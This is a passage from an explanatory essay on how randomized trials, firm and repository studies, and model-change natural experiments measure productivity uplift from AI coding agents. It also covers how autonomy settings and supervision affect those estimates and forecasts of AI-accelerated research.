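One way around these problems is to give every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All worked on the same task, which was to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model.

Each participant had eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 of those hours to match the performance of participants with Opus 4.6 after all eight. METR reports this as a 1.8x speedup.

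The fixed task removes task selection, and no participant risked being assigned to work without AI. The timing is also explicit. But without a no-AI group, the pilot can't measure the uplift from AI as a whole. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as working by hand, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but the 1.5 is a made-up figure and the pilot could not measure the real one.

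The speedup at a given level of performance also depends on how quickly progress slows. Suppose that participants with Opus 4.6 had a script running 3.0 times as fast as the original after four hours, and 3.1 times as fast after eight. Participants with Fable 5 who reached 3.1 in 4.4 hours would get a 1.8x speedup, although their script was never much faster than the Opus 4.6 group's. If the Opus 4.6 group had instead improved steadily over the eight hours, the same 1.8x would indicate a substantial lead. One task can't show whether either pattern holds for other tasks, and making a script faster is unusually well suited to AI because every attempt gets a score.

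#### What a limit on human time leaves open

METR held the task and the amount of human attention constant and varied the model. An eight-hour limit on attention doesn't fix how much work the agent does, because that depends on how people supervise it. Suppose a participant needs 6 minutes to read the last result and give new instructions, and the agent then works for 30 minutes. If she watches it work, each round uses 36 minutes of her attention and she completes 13 rounds in eight hours. If she leaves while it works and that time isn't counted, each round uses only 6 minutes and she completes 80 rounds, which would take 48 hours of elapsed time.

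Participants may well have been more willing to let the stronger model work unsupervised. Part of the 1.8x would then come from looser supervision, which is a real benefit of the better model but would disappear if an employer required approval of every command. Random assignment makes the two groups' earlier habits similar on average, but the groups may still supervise differently once they are using different models.

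METR calls the runs "hybrid (human + AI)". The 1.8x speedup compares hybrid runs with other hybrid runs, so it doesn't measure what the person added. If Fable 5 could have reached the same performance alone overnight, the 4.4 hours of human work up to that point contributed little, and the result mostly describes the model. If it would have got stuck after an hour alone, the person was essential. The speedup would be the same in both cases, even though they have opposite implications for how much autonomy to grant.

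In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026), registered in August, employees at a firm's sites in India spend a single day working on tasks with different tiers of AI. The outcome is the share of points they earn on a scoring guide. The same models also attempt every task without human involvement, and the difference between the two scores shows what the employees contribute at each tier. Bennett and colleagues also plan to test whether AI helps less when the requirements arrive as an interview transcript, which somebody has to interpret first. An agent working alone would seem most likely to go wrong on these tasks, since it can't ask the person who was interviewed.

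### Anthropic's trial with social scientists

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, published in December 2026, reports a much longer trial of access to Claude Code. Starting in March, the researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, the tool for two months. They then surveyed these 400 and a control group over six months.

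*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects than the 560 in the control group. There was no clear increase in papers submitted or posted: the estimate was a 3.5% rise, with an interval from -6.4% to +14.5%, so a modest gain remains possible. Six months is short for academic work, and a project begun in April may be far from submission in September. The researchers reported the outcomes themselves, except for a quality score that Claude Opus 5.5 assigned to their papers, which did not differ between the groups.

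#### What "access" meant

The treatment was a free subscription to Claude Max, a paid plan that includes Claude Code. A recruitment notice that MIT circulated, apparently for the same study, describes the same offer and says Anthropic donated the accounts. Nobody in the treated group had to use Claude Code, and people in the control group could buy it.

Both groups made use of that freedom, so the trial compared two groups that each contained users and non-users of AI, in somewhat different proportions. In the treated group, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The shares were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for checking whether results hold up under other assumptions. When the free months ended, 31% of the treated group and 14% of the control group paid for Claude Max.

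The 14% is the effect of the offer, and the effect on people who changed how they worked could be much larger. Suppose the offer turned 20 of every 100 researchers into regular users of a coding agent and made no difference to the other 80. If all 100 would otherwise have started the same number of projects, those 20 must have started 70% more to raise the average by 14%. If the offer had changed the habits of 60 researchers instead, they would have needed to start only 23% more. A university that plans to buy licenses for everyone can use the 14% more or less directly, provided its staff would be as free to ignore them as the participants were. The 14% doesn't measure how much an agent helps someone who uses it every day.

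Autonomy could also vary among the researchers who did use Claude Code. One might have approved each step of a data analysis, while another handed over a dataset and returned to a finished set of tables. Both had access and count equally in the average.

The trial's date gives some indication of which was more common. Until mid-August, new Claude Code sessions on the Max plan started in Manual mode unless the user had chosen another default. For people who had never used a coding agent, it would therefore usually have stopped for approval before editing a file or running a script. Anthropic had found that new users in general used full auto-approve in only about a fifth of sessions. The trial probably measured mostly novices who supervised the agent fairly closely, and a repeat with the same model and today's default could give a different result.

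The default changed to auto mode during the trial. Participants who joined in March had finished their free months by then, but the surveys continued until September. After the free months, treated researchers were about twice as likely as the control group to be paying for Claude Max, so the change probably affected more treated researchers than controls. If auto mode helps people start projects, some of the 14% could come from a product change that wasn't part of the planned treatment. The effect is unlikely to be large, since the change could have reached only a minority of participants, and only in the last weeks of the follow-up.

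#### Volunteers and recruits

The researchers also followed about 250 social scientists who already used coding agents. According to Faisal, these early adopters started 24% more projects and posted 27% more papers than the others, and their papers scored higher on quality. Randomly assigned access to a similar tool produced 14% more projects but no clear gain in papers or quality.

Some of that gap may be a real benefit of longer practice or greater autonomy, because early adopters had more time to learn how to delegate. Much of it is probably selection, as people who seek out new tools may have been more productive to begin with. Developers who choose auto-approve differ from those who don't in much the same way, so a comparison of permission modes without random assignment could easily be wrong by as much as this one, even if the study recorded every setting correctly.

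| Trial | Randomized | Tool and model | Permission mode, sandbox and supervision | Clock or outcome | Result with AI |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Copilot trial, 2023 | Access | GitHub Copilot with an early Codex model | Suggestions only, which programmers accepted or ignored | Time on one set task | 56% less time |
| Three company experiments with Copilot | Access | GitHub Copilot | Mainly suggestions, with little to set | Pull requests | 26% more output |
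| Google's internal trial | Access | Internal AI features; silent on the model | Little to set | Time on a set task | 21% less time |
| METR, early 2025 | Access, task by task | Participants' choice, mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Free; supervision partly recorded; main text silent on permission mode and sandbox | Self-reported working time | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025 | Access, task by task | Current tools, including agents | Free; silent on permission mode and sandbox | Self-reported time, unreliable with several agents | 18% less time (returning developers) and 4% less (new ones); both intervals include zero |
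| METR pilot, November 2026 | Model | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | Not randomized | Active human time on one set task | Fable 5 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | Two months of access | Claude Code | Not randomized; use itself was voluntary | Projects and papers over six months | 14% more projects started; no clear change in papers |

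## What studies of firms, repositories and model changes can separate

Company records and GitHub, where many developers store and review code, cover far more people than any trial of coding tools has recruited. These people weren't randomly assigned to work with an agent, so researchers rely on timing. They look at what changed when a firm adopted an agent, a vendor changed a default or a model became unavailable. The autonomy setting may have changed at the same time.

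### Comparing changes instead of levels

A firm that adopts coding agents may already have had faster developers. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change at that firm with the change at a firm that didn't adopt them. For example, developers at the adopting firm might go from 10 merged pull requests a week each to 13, while developers at a firm without agents go from 8 to 9 over the same months.

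effect of adoption = (13 − 10) − (9 − 8) = 2 pull requests a week

Measuring each firm's change from its own earlier level removes lasting differences between the two firms. Subtracting the other firm's change removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as a holiday. The estimate is right if the adopting firm would also have gained 1 pull request without agents. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. In a staggered version, many firms adopt at different dates, and those that have adopted are compared with those that haven't yet.

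The method can't separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time. If the adopting firm also let its developers turn off approvals that month, the 2 extra pull requests are the joint effect of the agent and the looser approval rule. Settings can also drift later. If the adopting firm has reached 15 pull requests one year later while the other firm is still at 9, the estimate doubles to 4. Better models, more practice or developers no longer approving each step could all explain the increase.

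### Firms that adopt agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applied a staggered design to 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of software teams. The data run from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code changes, meetings and the tasks that teams record in Jira.

| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
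| Lines of code added | 12% more, not significant | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not significant | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and finished projects | No significant change | No significant change |

For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% in the number of finished tasks. This count would miss a gain in output if tasks had become larger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time didn't change.

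They trace the gap between code and finished work to code review, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

This study defines adoption at the firm level, so a developer who never opens the agent counts as treated if her employer has adopted it. Chen and Stratton think this is probably why they found smaller gains than some other studies. They have usage records for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, but they don't list permission modes among their data. The 30% is therefore an average over whatever settings developers at the adopting firms used.

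When a firm adopts agents may also be related to the autonomy setting it uses. Chen and Stratton argue that firms vary widely in how long they take over security checks, legal approval and pilots, for reasons that have little to do with how fast they are growing. That is plausible, but a firm with a slow security department may also forbid auto-approve. Early adopters would then tend to use agents under looser rules than late adopters, and comparing the two groups' gains would partly measure the effect of those rules.

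*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses a cleaner source of variation in when firms adopted Copilot. It compares firms whose GitHub contracts came up for review earlier or later, since the review date affected when they adopted the tool. However, it measures hiring and employment rather than productivity, and the review date influences only whether developers have Copilot, not how closely they supervise it.

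### Did the checking move to reviewers?

Autonomy could contribute to the review bottleneck. If a developer leaves the agent alone and skims the result, mistakes that she would have caught at an approval prompt reach her reviewer. In the web shop, turning approvals off cut her active time from 45 minutes to 20. If her reviewer then needed 30 extra minutes, the company would have lost 5 minutes of working time, although her own record would show a saving of 25.

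Chen and Stratton's data don't test this hypothesis. Reviews would also take longer if agents produced more code than reviewers could handle. Higher volume doesn't easily explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of changes, but agents might write worse code than people under every autonomy setting, or reviewers might be stricter with code they know came from an AI. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether revisions rose more among developers who had stopped approving actions.

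The timing is some evidence against the hypothesis. The data end in March 2026, when Claude Code still required manual approval by default, so the bottleneck appeared before automatic approval became standard. However, developers could already turn approvals off.

### Tools that come with their own supervision

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They came closer to studying supervision style because they separated tools by how the developer works with them: autocomplete, "sync" agents that edit code alongside the developer, and "async" agents that take a task and work on it without oversight.

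Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. The cumulative gain was about 140% with sync agents and about 180% with async agents. Async agents thus added roughly 17% to the commits of developers who already had the other tools (2.8 / 2.4 = 1.17).

The 17% doesn't isolate the effect of working unsupervised, because async agents also run on remote computers and may use different models, and developers probably give them different tasks. The extra commits are those the agents made themselves, and they count whether or not they led to anything useful. Claude Code on a developer's own machine counts as a sync agent in every permission mode, so most of the variation in permission modes falls within one category.

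The gains were smaller at stages closer to a finished product, much as they were in Chen and Stratton's firms. Sync agents increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for async agents, which can't release software directly. The study therefore can't show whether work done with less supervision reaches users more or less often.

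Repositories, which hold a project's code and its history, contain a few traces of supervision. Git records who wrote a change separately from who committed it, and *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) uses this to compare pull requests. Projects merged about 48% of those that an agent both wrote and committed, 64% of those that an agent wrote and a person committed, and 82% of those that a person both wrote and committed. The gap between the first and last groups remained at 25 to 49 percentage points among pull requests with similar numbers of commits, and within each agent that had enough data.

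This pattern could arise because people improved the code they handled or because they put their names only to drafts that were already promising. Git also doesn't record whether anyone approved the agent's commands while it worked. A developer could turn approvals off, glance at the result and commit it under her own name.

Studies of repositories often define adoption loosely as well. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) dates it from a project's first month with a pull request attributed to an agent. A project counts as an adopter whether one person tried an agent once or its developers hand most of their work to agents. The paper's results suggest diminishing returns for projects that already used AI, but a project's earlier tools may also have affected how much freedom its developers gave the agent.

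### When Cursor made its agent the default

A 2025 study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago comes closest to a natural experiment in autonomy. Cursor had offered an agent since November 2024, alongside a chat window and a tool for writing and editing code. In February 2025 it made the agent the default for new and existing users. Developers didn't choose the date, so the usual problem of the keenest people switching first is much less of a concern.

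Sarkar compared 24 organizations that had access to Cursor with 8 that didn't. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, weekly merges rose 39% after the default changed, and the share of code that developers reverted didn't change significantly over the next six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that the share of bug fixes fell. This is some evidence that the extra code wasn't much worse than earlier code.

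The 39% isn't the effect of the default alone, because Cursor changed several other things in the same release. Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025) lists these among others:

- The agent could search the web without an explicit command.
- In "Yolo mode", it could use connected outside tools automatically.
- After 25 tool calls, the user could press "continue" to let it go on.

Anthropic also released Claude 3.7 Sonnet within a week, so Cursor's users got a stronger model at almost the same time. Difference-in-differences would remove the effects of these changes if the comparison organizations had also received them, but those organizations didn't have Cursor and so received none of its new features. No group of Cursor users kept the old default either, because the company switched everyone at once. The comparison group had only 8 organizations, so one unusual firm could noticeably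 shift the result.

The change also affected more than permissions, because it gave developers who had been asking for single edits a tool that could take on a whole task. Whether the tool's actions needed approval was a separate matter. Users could also still pick an "Edit" or "Ask" mode, according to Cursor's *V0.46 Available Now on Mac & Windows!* The study is therefore good evidence that a vendor's default can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much developers gain by turning approvals off.

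Sarkar also found that developers with one standard deviation (6.6 years) more experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. More experienced developers were also more likely to plan before asking for code, and people who planned first had higher acceptance rates. Better instructions probably explain part of this. But a high acceptance rate can also mean that someone reads the code less carefully, as can happen with permission prompts.

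### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Access returned on July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to study the same developers with and without the model. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Pro.

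Hua compared 297 GitHub developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5, before or after its suspension, raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points compared with the suspension period (interval -1.4 to +4.3).

As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5's release. Nobody had the model in either period, so the difference should have been close to zero. It was -2.6 points (-6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger than the main estimate. The design can rule out a big effect on merging but can't detect a small one.

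The group also didn't always use Fable 5 when it had access. The model appeared in 82% of the group's pull requests in the three days before the suspension but in only 27% after access came back. Allowing for this, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used the model, with an interval from -2.6 to +8.0.

#### What stayed the same

Another comparison in the paper shows the value of following the same people. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, the merge rate for pull requests that named Opus 4.8 was 2.6 percentage points higher than for those that named Fable 5. A leaderboard based on these rates would have ranked Opus 4.8, the older and weaker model, first. The gap was 2.1 points among developers who used both models. Within the same developer and repository, it fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Much of Opus 4.8's lead came from who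 used it and on which projects.

In the suspension study, each developer brought the same skill to both models. Everyone used Claude Code, so the harness was largely the same too. A developer's usual permission mode, allow rules and employer would also cancel out of the comparison if none of them changed when Fable 5 became unavailable.

That last condition may not hold for the permission mode. Someone who had let Fable 5 work alone might have gone back to approving commands when she had to use Opus 4.8. Hua doesn't discuss permission modes, and pull requests don't record them. In a sample of merged pull requests made with Claude, only about 1% of the descriptions even included the model's name. Speed and usage limits may also have changed with the model, so Hua describes the result as the overall effect of losing and regaining Fable 5.

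#### What a merge leaves out

If developers did supervise the weaker model more closely, the merge rate could have stayed the same while the work took more of their time. Suppose a repair takes the web shop's developer 20 minutes of active time with Fable 5 and 40 with Opus 4.8, because she watches the older model more carefully. She merges the change the same afternoon either way, so the merge rate is 100% with both models, even though Fable 5 halves her active time.

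Merging is also a weak test of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was open for less than half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, and a developer who has stopped reading the agent's code closely may be satisfied sooner. More than nine in ten pull requests ended in a merge, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly.

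Hua also looked at model upgrades in 2026, using outcomes that could vary more. Developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (-4.9% to +10.2%). The share of pull requests that failed an automated check rose by 0.3 percentage points (-1.4 to +2.0). These results make a large hidden gain in merged work less likely, but none of them measures a developer's time, and the paper's title, taken literally, claims more than its data show.

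Across five upgrades and 1,208 developers, the pooled change in merge rate was -0.9 points (-1.9 to +0.2). Each comparison covered the week before and the week after a release. Claude Code's switch to auto mode on August 14 fell outside all of these periods, so it didn't distort the estimates.

However, such short windows could miss slower changes in habits. Sarkar's later work with Cursor followed developers at 500 companies. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that these developers began giving improved models more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. If people take as long to loosen their supervision, a study that ends after a week or two will mostly measure the new model under the old habits.

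Hua's explanation, which seems plausible, is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a stronger model would mainly help developers who hand over harder tasks, and they may be the same people who supervise least. An average over all developers would hide this gain, and researchers can't look for it without records of permission modes.

### Reviews that changed without agents

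Developers may check work less carefully once they get used to a machine that is usually right. Awan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, looked for this complacency among 669 developers in 103 repositories. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents were introduced. A researcher making a simple before-and-after comparison would probably have attributed these changes to the agents.

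But the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan and colleagues attribute the lighter reviews to wider changes in software development. The remaining effects were a large one on pull request descriptions, which grew 76.8% longer, and smaller improvements in testing. They conclude that developers put more effort into documentation and tests. But agents can write both, so longer descriptions don't necessarily mean that anyone worked harder on them.

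These lighter reviews don't necessarily contradict the slower and more heavily commented ones that Chen and Stratton found, because the settings differ. In a company, a colleague often has to approve a change, whereas most authors in Hua's public sample had nobody else's approval. Looser supervision can shift work to a reviewer only if the project has one; otherwise, the missed mistakes stay in the code.

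The comparison group may also have used more AI than it appeared. In Hua's sample of merged pull requests made with Claude, about 22% had no line in the description crediting Claude. If some of Awan and colleagues' control developers were using agents unnoticed, subtracting their change would remove part of the effect that agents had on reviews. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing control users from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had agents. However, their estimate can then include the effects of anything else that changed during that year, such as how developers supervised the AI tools they already had.

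## From measured uplift to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use uplift estimates to predict AI progress. If AI helps the researchers who build it, better models arrive sooner and then help the researchers more. To estimate this effect, a forecaster has to convert a speedup on coding tasks into an uplift for a researcher's whole job, and then convert that uplift into a rate of AI progress. The autonomy setting affects the coding speedup, so a forecaster who doesn't know the setting may start from a speedup that is wrong for the researchers in her forecast.

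### From faster coding to faster research

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates the uplift of researchers at Anthropic. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having researchers do everything, including thinking and meetings, at twice the speed. His model divides research into coding and all other work, and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

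- U is the researcher uplift.
- β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. Kwa uses 0.5.
- g is the coding speedup, meaning how much more code a researcher produces per hour of coding.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Well above 1, either can largely replace the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes U = g^β.

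Suppose β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. For a coding speedup of 2, 2^(−0.5) is 0.707. Averaging that with 1 gives 0.854, and raising the result to the power −2 gives an uplift of about 1.37. A coding speedup of 3 gives about 1.61. A forecaster who used 3 when the truth was 2 would overstate the coding speedup by 50% but the uplift by only 17%. The error shrinks because coding is only part of the job and the other part limits the total. Infinitely fast coding would give an uplift of only 4. With σ = 2, the error would shrink less, to 33%, because the uplift would rise from 1.5 to 2.

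Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, in which the pace of AI research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, uplifts of 1.37 and 1.61 make research 1.19 and 1.30 times as fast. These speeds differ by only 9%, but the gain from AI is 19% in one case and 30% in the other, so an error in the coding speedup can still matter substantially.

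The autonomy setting can cause larger errors than that. Suppose all of a researcher's coding went like the repair of the web shop:

| Supervision and clock | Coding speedup | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Agent left alone, elapsed time | 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Every command approved, either clock | 2 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Agent left alone, active human time | 4.5 | 1.85 | 1.40 |

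The model is the same in all three rows, yet the research speedup from AI ranges from 5% to 40%. Kwa's formula concerns how researchers divide their own hours, so active human time is the best input if they do something useful while the agent works. If they sit and watch, elapsed time is more accurate.

### Eight times as much code

Kwa has no measured coding speedup for Anthropic, so he starts from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

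Code output depends on both how fast people code and how much time they spend on it:

growth in code output = coding speedup × (coding time now / coding time before AI)

The model also determines how researchers would divide their time if they wanted to get the most research done. Kwa can therefore work out which coding speedup would produce eight times as much code for each value of σ:

| σ | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
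| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code can't replace other work, researchers spend most of their time on the other work, and only an enormous coding speedup could explain the eightfold increase in output. If it can, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The uplift is about 2.8 either way. The match is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels when output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8.

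The estimate is much more sensitive to β. With σ = 1, the uplift is 8^β, which is 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β and recommends varying it in a fuller analysis.

An advantage of starting from code output is that it already reflects whatever autonomy settings Anthropic's staff used. The resulting estimate is for those people under those settings, so it may not apply to a company that requires approval for every command. It also doesn't show how much of the uplift came from better models.

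#### Reasons for a lower estimate

Kwa gives three plausible reasons why the true uplift could be below 2, and looser supervision could make each of them worse.

AI may write more lines of code for the same functionality. In METR's early-2025 trial, 10 developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks that allowed AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, real output has grown only 4.4-fold. Kwa also points out that researchers who code very fast may not have time to read the code, which could make it even longer.

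Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web interface for long agent runs and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Such extras take very little effort with an agent that needs no approvals.

Finally, the model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. They may instead spend more time on code because working with agents is fun.

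In another version of the model, AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. With the correction for longer code, it is between 1.84 and 2.08. The distinction between low and high stakes may partly reflect autonomy settings, since developers are probably more willing to let an agent work unsupervised on a chart than on the code that trains a model.

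Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too strong a conclusion from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of the code has very little value, real output has grown only about 2.5-fold. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, that gives an uplift of 1.6.

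Rush's numbers are guesses, but so is the assumption that eight times as many lines of code means nearly eight times as much useful code. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by checking how much of the new code its researchers use, and whether code from auto-approved sessions is longer or less useful than the rest.

### What technical workers report

Forecasters can also ask people how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and published the results in May. It asked separately about speed, which compares how long tasks take with and without AI, and value, which is how much more the work done with AI is worth to the person's team or leadership.

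The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents estimated that the increase in value had been 1.3x in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5x by March 2027.

Extra tasks, which also inflated METR's transcript estimates, can raise the speedup without adding much value. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI does nothing for the rest of the week, the calculated speedup is still 3.9x (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), though the website may be worth very little. People are more likely to take on such extra work when agents are idle, so looser autonomy settings could raise reported speed more than value.

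METR gives several reasons to doubt even the answers about value:

- Developers in its early-2025 trial had greatly overestimated the time they saved.
- METR's own staff, who know about that error, reported the smallest gains of any group.
- Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated it.
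- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with unusual views on AI.

The survey also asked which permissions people give their agents and how they review the results. METR has not analyzed those answers, so the survey can't yet show whether people who grant more autonomy report larger gains. Even if they do, those people may be more enthusiastic about AI and more inclined to overestimate how much it helps them.

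Anthropic runs similar surveys of its staff, and the median reported uplift in March 2026 was 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought AI was very unlikely to be as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and criticized its sample size, framing and coarse answer options.

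Records of finished work avoid the problem of faulty memory but not the problem of extra tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It used three AI models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only two days out of 101, but the share was also about 1% in the next two quarters, so the increase looks real.

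Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, as METR did with its transcript estimates. The data also don't include permission modes or the number of agents each person ran. In that quarter, OpenAI's staff already relied heavily on Auto-review and parallel agents, so better models and looser supervision could both explain the increase.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

Forecasters need to know whether AI is speeding up AI research. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks analyzing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

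METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main public evidence is an index of benchmark results, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

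METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are another possible explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress in three of four measures and linked it to these models. A new way of training models can speed up progress without any help from AI agents. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

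Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. The redactions are understandable, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the number that matters most to a forecast.

It is unclear whether METR considered how Anthropic's staff supervise their agents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data it received, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores, analyses of AI speedup and interviews. The description doesn't mention permission modes or supervision, although the interviews or the redacted evidence may have covered them.

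Supervision matters for explaining the result, even though it doesn't directly affect a model's benchmark score. METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. If AI caused most of the acceleration, it probably did so largely by helping people, and how much it helped depended partly on how they worked with it.

The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as before, if the speedup is plausibly attributable to AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. A speedup from looser supervision would count toward such a threshold, since AI would still be doing the work, but forecasters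 need to know how much looser supervision contributed to predict future progress.

### Forecasts that use uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's doubling and works back to the uplift that would explain it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improved faster, they must have done so at about 2 to 3 times the old rate for overall progress to double.
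2. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power in roughly equal measure. If computing power doesn't grow faster, the uplift to labor has to be the square of the acceleration, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The uplift therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, and Cotra suggests that it may now be about 10.

If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report. Their reports are weak support for her estimate, because people have greatly overestimated their own gains before.

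Working backward also enlarges errors, while Kwa's formula shrinks them. Squaring METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an uplift of 1.7 to 9, even before the other two steps. An uplift of 10 would be far above Kwa's 2.5 from the second quarter. Models improved in the meantime, and Cotra's figure covers all work rather than just coding, but neither seems likely to explain the whole gap.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an older model, uses uplift more directly. It estimates how long people without AI would need to get from one AI capability milestone to the next, and how much AI speeds up research at each milestone. A step that would take three years without AI takes one year if AI triples the speed of research and 18 months if AI doubles it. An error in the estimated speedup therefore changes the forecast by the same factor. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially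 on intuitive judgment.

Neither forecast has a separate term for the autonomy setting, but the setting could matter in models of the feedback loop itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasizes the generation time, which is the time it takes to go from better AI to better research to still better AI. Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. That seems impossible as long as every round includes a decision that takes a person an hour.

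The generation time is a form of elapsed time, while Kwa's uplift is closer to active human time. In the web shop, leaving the agent alone cut the developer's active time but made the repair take longer. If the same happened in research, leaving agents alone would let researchers get more done in total, but each round of the loop would take longer.

### Time horizons and the deployment overhang

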